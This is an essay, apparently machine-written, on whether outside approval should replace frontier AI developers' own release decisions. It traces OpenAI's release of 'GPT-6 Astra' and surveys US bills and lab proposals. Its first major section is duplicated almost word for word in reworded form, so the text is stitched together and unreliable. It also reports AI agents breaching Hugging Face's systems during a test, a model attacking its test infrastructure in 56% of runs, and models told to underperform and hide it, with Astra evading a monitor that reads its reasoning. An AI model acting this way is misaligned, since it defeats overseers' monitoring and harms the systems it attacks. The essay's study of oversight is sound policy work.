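# Whether Outside Approval Could Replace AI Developers' Own Judgment on Releasing Models

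## How a developer decides to release a model today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models, and each of these developers (or labs) decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Drug makers, by contrast, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a medicine. The equivalent for AI would be pre-approval, a rule that a developer may not release a model until an outside body approves it. Congress has enacted no such rule. *United States* (2026), a survey of emerging American requirements by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, mentions several bipartisan bills that would require evaluations before deployment or create powers to suspend a model, but none of them is law yet.

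OpenAI published several accounts of the weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so the release is a useful example of how a developer makes this decision in practice.

### From training to release

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. In post-training, the developer shapes it into something people can use, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), where the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. Risk can arise at this point, before anyone outside has access. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model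 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted a large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The developer then runs evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Much of the work is elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability, because a weak result may only mean that the testers failed to do so. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they still treat the score as a lower bound. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had been trained on some of the material, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While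 working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate sessions led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI then compared the results with its safety framework, the published policy in which a developer states which capabilities trigger which precautions. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. One way to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A covered model is one that is subject to the rules of a law or framework. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans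 to release, as well as powerful agents used only inside the company.

Test scores inform a developer's finding about a model's capability but do not settle it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the company's indicative score on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High on biology. It placed Astra below High on self-improvement. On cybersecurity, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

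A High finding in cybersecurity triggers requirements for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, and a Critical finding extends them to development. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted its use at first. It also automatically monitored everything Astra did with tools. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

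Developers also add safeguards for outside users: refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. They test these mainly with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the July incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

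The system card also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that reasoning is one of the things OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and Sol nearly always. Someone therefore had to weigh Astra's better measured behaviour against a weaker means of catching bad behaviour, and no threshold in the framework sets how much each should count.

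OpenAI released Astra in steps. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. By the end of September, it had corrected a set of health scores in the system card, rewritten parts of its account of alignment, and added appendices on two further models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Under the framework, a later change needs a new review if it means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. In doubtful cases, a committee inside OpenAI decides.

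### Who signs

That committee is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards, and it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. *Path to Astra* gives OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient but does not name who made the decision.

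The process has since become more formal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI still conducts all of these reviews itself.

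Anthropic decides in a similar way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on risk assessments and on the deployment plans that depend on them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must explicitly approve a decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

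### What pre-approval would change

Several arrangements put an outsider near this process without giving the outsider a vote on release.

- Notification: the developer tells an authority about a model or an incident and needs no answer. Under New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027, large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
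- Testing without a veto: an external evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer that tests models or reviews risk assessments, examines the model, and the developer may release it whatever the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal testing body, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. UK AISI measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what that reasoning contains, but it did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors. It had limited time and could not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI released the model with that part unfinished.
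- Audit: an outsider checks, usually at intervals, whether a developer followed the law or its own policy. Anthropic commissions such a review about once a year, and it covers procedure only, leaving aside whether the decisions were good ones.
- Withdrawal: an authority can order a model off the market after release. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the obvious example. This power comes into play only once people have the model, and it is worth little if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to copy.

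In practice the categories overlap. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's framework for AI models, which the government had not published by mid-October, as a de facto licensing system. Whether a nominally voluntary test amounts to a licence depends on whether the developer could in practice release the model after a bad result or before getting any result. The review clock, meaning how long the reviewer has and what happens when that time runs out, matters for the same reason. If the model is then approved automatically, a slow reviewer has no veto.

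Pre-approval determines when an outside body acts and whether it can stop a release, but not whose judgment counts. The body could replace the developer's judgment with its own. For Astra, officials would have weighed the better behaviour against the poorer monitoring and reached their own answer. Or it could check the developer's judgment, so that OpenAI would do the weighing and the reviewer would assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Or it could set a minimum, such as barring general sale of any model with Critical cyber ability unless tests show that its protection against jailbreaks meets a set standard. The developer could be stricter than the minimum and would still decide anything the minimum leaves out. A legislature could attach a veto to any of these, but the resulting institutions would be very different and need very different amounts of expertise.

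### The case for taking the decision away

A developer collects the revenue from a release, while a severe harm would fall mostly on other people. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When the rules are unclear, the developer therefore has a financial stake in how it interprets them. A developer may still care about safety, and OpenAI clearly spent money and time on Astra's safeguards.

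In February 2026 outside experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risc came with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) returned to the dispute after the Hugging Face incident, in which the models reportedly ran on their own for days. The framework's wording allows both readings. It mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the risk, but the line requiring the safeguards, which concerns large-scale internal deployment, does not repeat the condition. A neutral reader might have sided with OpenAI, but no neutral party was responsible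 for deciding which reading was right.

A larger question of the same kind arose with Astra. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and said on 18 August that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later it concluded that its protections were sufficient. That conclusion may well have been correct, but OpenAI had written the rule and alone decided what satisfied it.

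A related worry is how few people are involved. An adviser whom the chief executive appoints and can overrule is a limited check, and the staff behind the advice work for the same company. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks while the company was streamlining before a stock-market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI denies having disbanded it. I put little weight on this episode while the facts are in dispute, though it does show how much depends on internal arrangements that a company can change.

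## How a developer decides to release a model today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models, and each of these developers (or labs) decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Drug makers, by contrast, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a medicine. The equivalent for AI would be pre-approval, a rule that a developer may not release a model until an outside body approves it. Congress has enacted no such rule. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, mentions several bipartisan bills in *United States* (2026), his survey of the emerging American requirements. The bills would require evaluations before deployment or create powers to suspend a model, but none is law yet.

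OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a useful example of how a developer makes this decision, because the company published several accounts of the preceding weeks.

### From training to release

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. In post-training, the developer shapes it into something people can use, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. Risk can arise at this stage, before anyone outside the developer has access. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model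 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The developer next runs evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A weak result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, so much of the work is bringing it out, which is called elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and still treat the score as a lower bound on the model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that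 runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI then compared the results with its safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. One way a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The models that a law or framework applies to are called covered models. Under OpenAI's framework, these are all frontier models the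 company plans to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance capability.

Test scores inform a developer's finding about a model's capabilities but don't settle it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the company's indicative score on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI treated the model as High on biology as a precaution. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) OpenAI placed Astra below High on self-improvement. On cybersecurity, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level.

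After a Critical finding, safeguards start during development, including internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, made the model pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted its use at first. It also set up automated monitoring wherever Astra used tools. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are paged, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

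Developers also add safeguards for outside users: refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to do what these safeguards should prevent. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

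The system card also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning. When testers told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and Sol nearly always. OpenAI therefore had to weigh Astra's better measured behaviour against a weaker means of catching bad behaviour, and the framework has no rule for how much improvement in one makes up for a loss in the other.

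Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations received Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores in the system card, rewritten parts of its account of alignment, and added appendices on two further models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Under the framework, a later change needs a new review if it means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, and a committee inside OpenAI decides doubtful cases.

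### Who signs

That committee is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards, and it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards were sufficient but did not name who made the decision.

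The process has since become more formal. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) with a safety review before a model moves to the next. OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

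Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on risk assessments and on the deployment plans that depend on them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must explicitly approve a decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

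### What pre-approval would change

Several arrangements put an outsider near this process without giving the outsider a vote on release.

- Notification: the developer tells an authority about a model or an incident and needs no answer. Under New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027, large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
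- Testing without a veto: an external evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer that tests models or reviews risk assessments, examines the model, and the developer may release it whatever the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal testing body, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. UK AISI tested abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, had limited time, and could not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI released the model with that part unfinished.
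- Audit: an outsider checks, usually at intervals, whether a developer followed the law or its own policy. Anthropic commissions such a review about once a year, and it covers procedure only, leaving aside whether the decisions were good ones.
- Withdrawal: an authority can order a model off the market after release. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example. This power comes into play only once people have the model, and it is worth little if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to copy.

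In practice the categories overlap. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for AI models, which the government had not published by mid-October, as a de facto licensing system. Whether a nominally voluntary test amounts to a licence depends on whether a developer could really release the model after a bad result, or without waiting for a result. The review clock, meaning the time a reviewer has and what happens when it runs out, matters for the same reason. If the model is then approved automatically, a reviewer who has not finished cannot block its release.

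Pre-approval determines when an outside body acts and whether it can stop a release, but not whose judgment counts. The body could replace the developer's judgment with its own. For Astra, officials would themselves have weighed the better behaviour against the poorer monitoring. It could instead check the developer's judgment, in which case OpenAI would do the weighing and the reviewer would ask whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Or it could set a minimum, for instance that no model with Critical cyber ability goes on general sale without protection against jailbreaks to some tested standard. The developer could be stricter than the minimum and would still decide anything the minimum left out. A legislature could attach a veto to any of these, but the resulting institutions would be very different and would need very different amounts of expertise.

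### The case for taking the decision away

A developer collects the revenue from a release, while a severe harm would fall mostly on other people. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Developers can still take safety seriously, as OpenAI did when it spent money and time on Astra's safeguards, but they have a financial stake in how they interpret unclear rules.

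In February 2026, outside experts claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required once GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) returned to the dispute after the Hugging Face incident, in which the models reportedly ran on their own for days. The framework's wording allows both readings. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but the line requiring the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment does not repeat that condition. No neutral party was responsible for deciding which reading was right, though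 one might have sided with OpenAI.

Astra raised a similar but larger question. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and concluded two weeks later that its protections were sufficient. That conclusion may well have been correct, but OpenAI had written the rule and was alone in deciding what satisfied it.

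A related worry is that few people are involved. An adviser whom the chief executive appoints and can overrule is a limited check, and the staff behind the advice work for the same employer. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and had described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The episode is weak evidence while the facts are in dispute.

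There is better evidence on pressure from competitors. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI confirms the facts, admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic has gone further by dropping a public commitment, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. That commitment applied whatever other companies did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause.

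Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It publishes nonbinding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances outside reviewers must comment publicly on that report, but they cannot block anything. Anthropic still commits to delay in one narrow case. If it has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

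Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the protections the old policy planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide, such as security against the most capable state hackers, described in a RAND report as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) saw no sense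 in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the result as replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. Anthropic has since stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in version 3.2 it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Being free to pause does not oblige Anthropic to do so, however, and the chief executive can propose the next revision as he proposed this one.

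Only some of Anthropic's reasons support outside approval. A regulator would have to say yes or no on the same ambiguous test results that troubled Anthropic. The argument about competition does support outside approval, because a rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting alone. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in its policy, which says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and judge whether each safety argument is adequate. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it has just loosened its own promise, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it.

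Still, developers have sometimes paused voluntarily. OpenAI did so in August, and it later held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited these pauses while calling for tighter outside rules.

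## Who would sign off, and with what power

Since 2023, legislators, researchers and AI developers have proposed more than a dozen designs for federal oversight of model releases. As of December 2026, none of them is law. Many would create something that could loosely be called approval, but whether the developer would lose the final say depends on a few drafting choices.

### The choices inside an approval rule

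A regulator could approve a company, a model or a change to a model. Licensing a company lets the regulator examine its security, staff and procedures and then trust it across many releases, though a licensed company can still make a bad decision about a particular model. Approving each model addresses the danger more directly, but the regulator has to repeat the review often. Developers also keep altering models after release, as OpenAI did when it built always-on agents on Astra. If a rule covers only new models, a developer has a reason to call a major advance an update.

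The rule must also define which models it covers. Most proposals count the arithmetic operations used in training, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers know this number before anyone tests the model, so the threshold is easy to apply, but it tracks danger only roughly. In its June framework for federal law, Anthropic (2026) expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. To keep the definition current, a 2024 Senate bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes at least every two years (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

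The alternative is to define covered models by what they can do. A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, covers any model that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition follows the danger more closely, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law would apply to it, and at first that would probably be the developer.

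The reviewer might be a government agency such as CAISI, a private firm with a government licence, an industry body or a court. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Any of these would need staff with scarce skills.

The burden of proof probably matters most. Under a permission rule, the developer must show that a model is safe enough, while under a power to intervene, the government must show that it is dangerous. If the outside body does nothing, the model stays off the market under a permission rule but can be released under a power to intervene. Evidence about new models is often thin, as Anthropic found with its biology tests, so whoever carries the burden will lose many of the close cases.

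A review deadline can shift the burden from the developer to the agency. If approval is automatic when the deadline passes, models that nobody has examined can be released. If the law instead treats a missed deadline as a refusal, the agency's delays hold up the developer's release.

Remedies range from publishing a report to fining the developer, limiting who may use a model, banning the next release, or ordering the model switched off. The developer will also want a right to appeal, and whether the model can stay on the market during the appeal can matter more than the verdict. A court case may outlast a model's time at the frontier, so a developer that wins after a year off the market gains little.

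### The licensing ideas of 2023 and 2024

Early proposals were bolder than most current ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. In July, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, some of them employed by AI developers, published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is deployed, and that models spread quickly. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option for enforcement.

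In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A licence would have depended on practices such as risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

*Certified Safe* (Cole Salvador, 2024) describes how a regulator could approve individual projects. A developer of one of the largest models would need the regulator's permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring after release. Approval before training is meant to catch dangers that arise inside the company, which a check at release would miss. But the model does not exist at that point, so the regulator can assess little except the developer's plans, security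 and record. Salvador also acknowledged that it would be hard to specify what a model must show to count as ready, to run reliable experiments on it, and to avoid requiring approval for harmless models.

### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI now wants much less than its chief executive asked for in 2023. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so legislators would have to decide when it did.

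CAISI would then test a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the remaining risk, and would recommend changes. It would have no power to approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings with its response. Later versions would need a new evaluation only above set thresholds. The law would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

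If CAISI had examined Astra under this scheme and found its jailbreak protection too weak, OpenAI could still have released the model as long as it published the finding and its response. The pressure would come from publicity. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to ban unevaluated frontier models from government systems. This would cost a developer some sales if its model had no recognised evaluation, but the ban would not apply to a model that was evaluated and did badly.

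OpenAI's position is in some tension with its own argument that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. It would give the government information but keep the release decision itself, on the grounds that a new institution should take on duties gradually and that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper. These are good reasons to delay a veto while CAISI is weak, but less persuasive reasons never to have one. OpenAI does leave room for CAISI to take on new responsibilities as needs become clearer.

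Warner's July bill, S. 5061, also gives the government access to models but no power to approve or block their release. Developers would register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights and operating details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That is at least $36.5 million over a year, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The 21 days are only a waiting period, so the agency would need some other legal power to act if it found something alarming.

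Warner has since introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. A Republican objection stopped the bill in the Senate in September. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that Warner will keep trying.

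Hawley's S. 2938, from 2025, sounds stricter, but as LegiSletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises it, developers would only have to take part in an evaluation, so one whose model got a terrible result would still meet the condition for release. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including as an open-source release, unless its developer took part in the Department of Energy's evaluation programme. LegiSletter puts the fine at $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would look at loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and what the bill calls "scheming behavior". Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar duty to participate in a much larger draft bill, published by the U.S. Senate.

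### Power to stop a model on stated grounds

Anthropic went further than OpenAI, stating in its framework that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The company recommends published risk reports, outside evaluation and penalties for false statements. It doesn't recommend a single design for blocking deployment, but it lays out possible approaches that legislators could combine.

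The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, with access to its most capable models and to unredacted reports, and the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. Under the blocking option, a government agency would look for four violations:

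- The developer has not completed or published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment, or the independent evaluation, found that its models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

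Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ordinary ban would affect the next model, while the one that caused the problem stayed on sale. The framework also doesn't require an outside evaluation before each release. A developer must publish a system card when it deploys a materially more capable model, but the independent evaluator works on a regular cycle and might not have seen that model. OpenAI's blueprint does include a test before release, but no power to block the release.

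The two companies' plans also differ in who bears the consequences when a review runs out of time. Under OpenAI's plan, a government reviewer that runs out of time loses its say in the release, while under Anthropic's, a developer that gives an evaluator too little time commits a violation. If an independent evaluator under Anthropic's framework had run out of time on Astra, as UK AISI did, the agency would have had grounds to act against the developer, but it would still have had to decide how much time was enough.

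Anthropic pays as much attention to limiting the agency's power as to granting it. One option is to make the agency go to court for every remedy, with provisional measures or a fast track for imminent risks. Another is to let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would also have to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy through expedited judicial review. The case for these limits is reasonable, since an official with unchecked discretion could punish a company for its politics or favour a competitor. But if the agency may not use its own judgment, it cannot stop a model it believes is dangerous when the developer and the evaluator both consider it acceptable. It could only challenge the evaluator's qualifications, independence or access.

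By November Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of harm exceeding $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

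On this account, the draft is narrower than the June list. Missing paperwork or a poor evaluator would no longer be enough to block a model, and automated AI research, one of the four risk categories in June, is not among the grounds. The casualty figures are still far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale of the draft's thresholds. The power could still be useful because the test concerns the risk of such harm, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge about something that had never happened.

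The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses similar numbers but leaves the first decision to an official. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It grew out of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act, according to Obernolte's office (2026).

The bill places more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's abilities, uses and risks no later than deployment, and again after a substantial modification such as releasing the weights. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must retain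 a private verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, that can inspect their unredacted records at any time.

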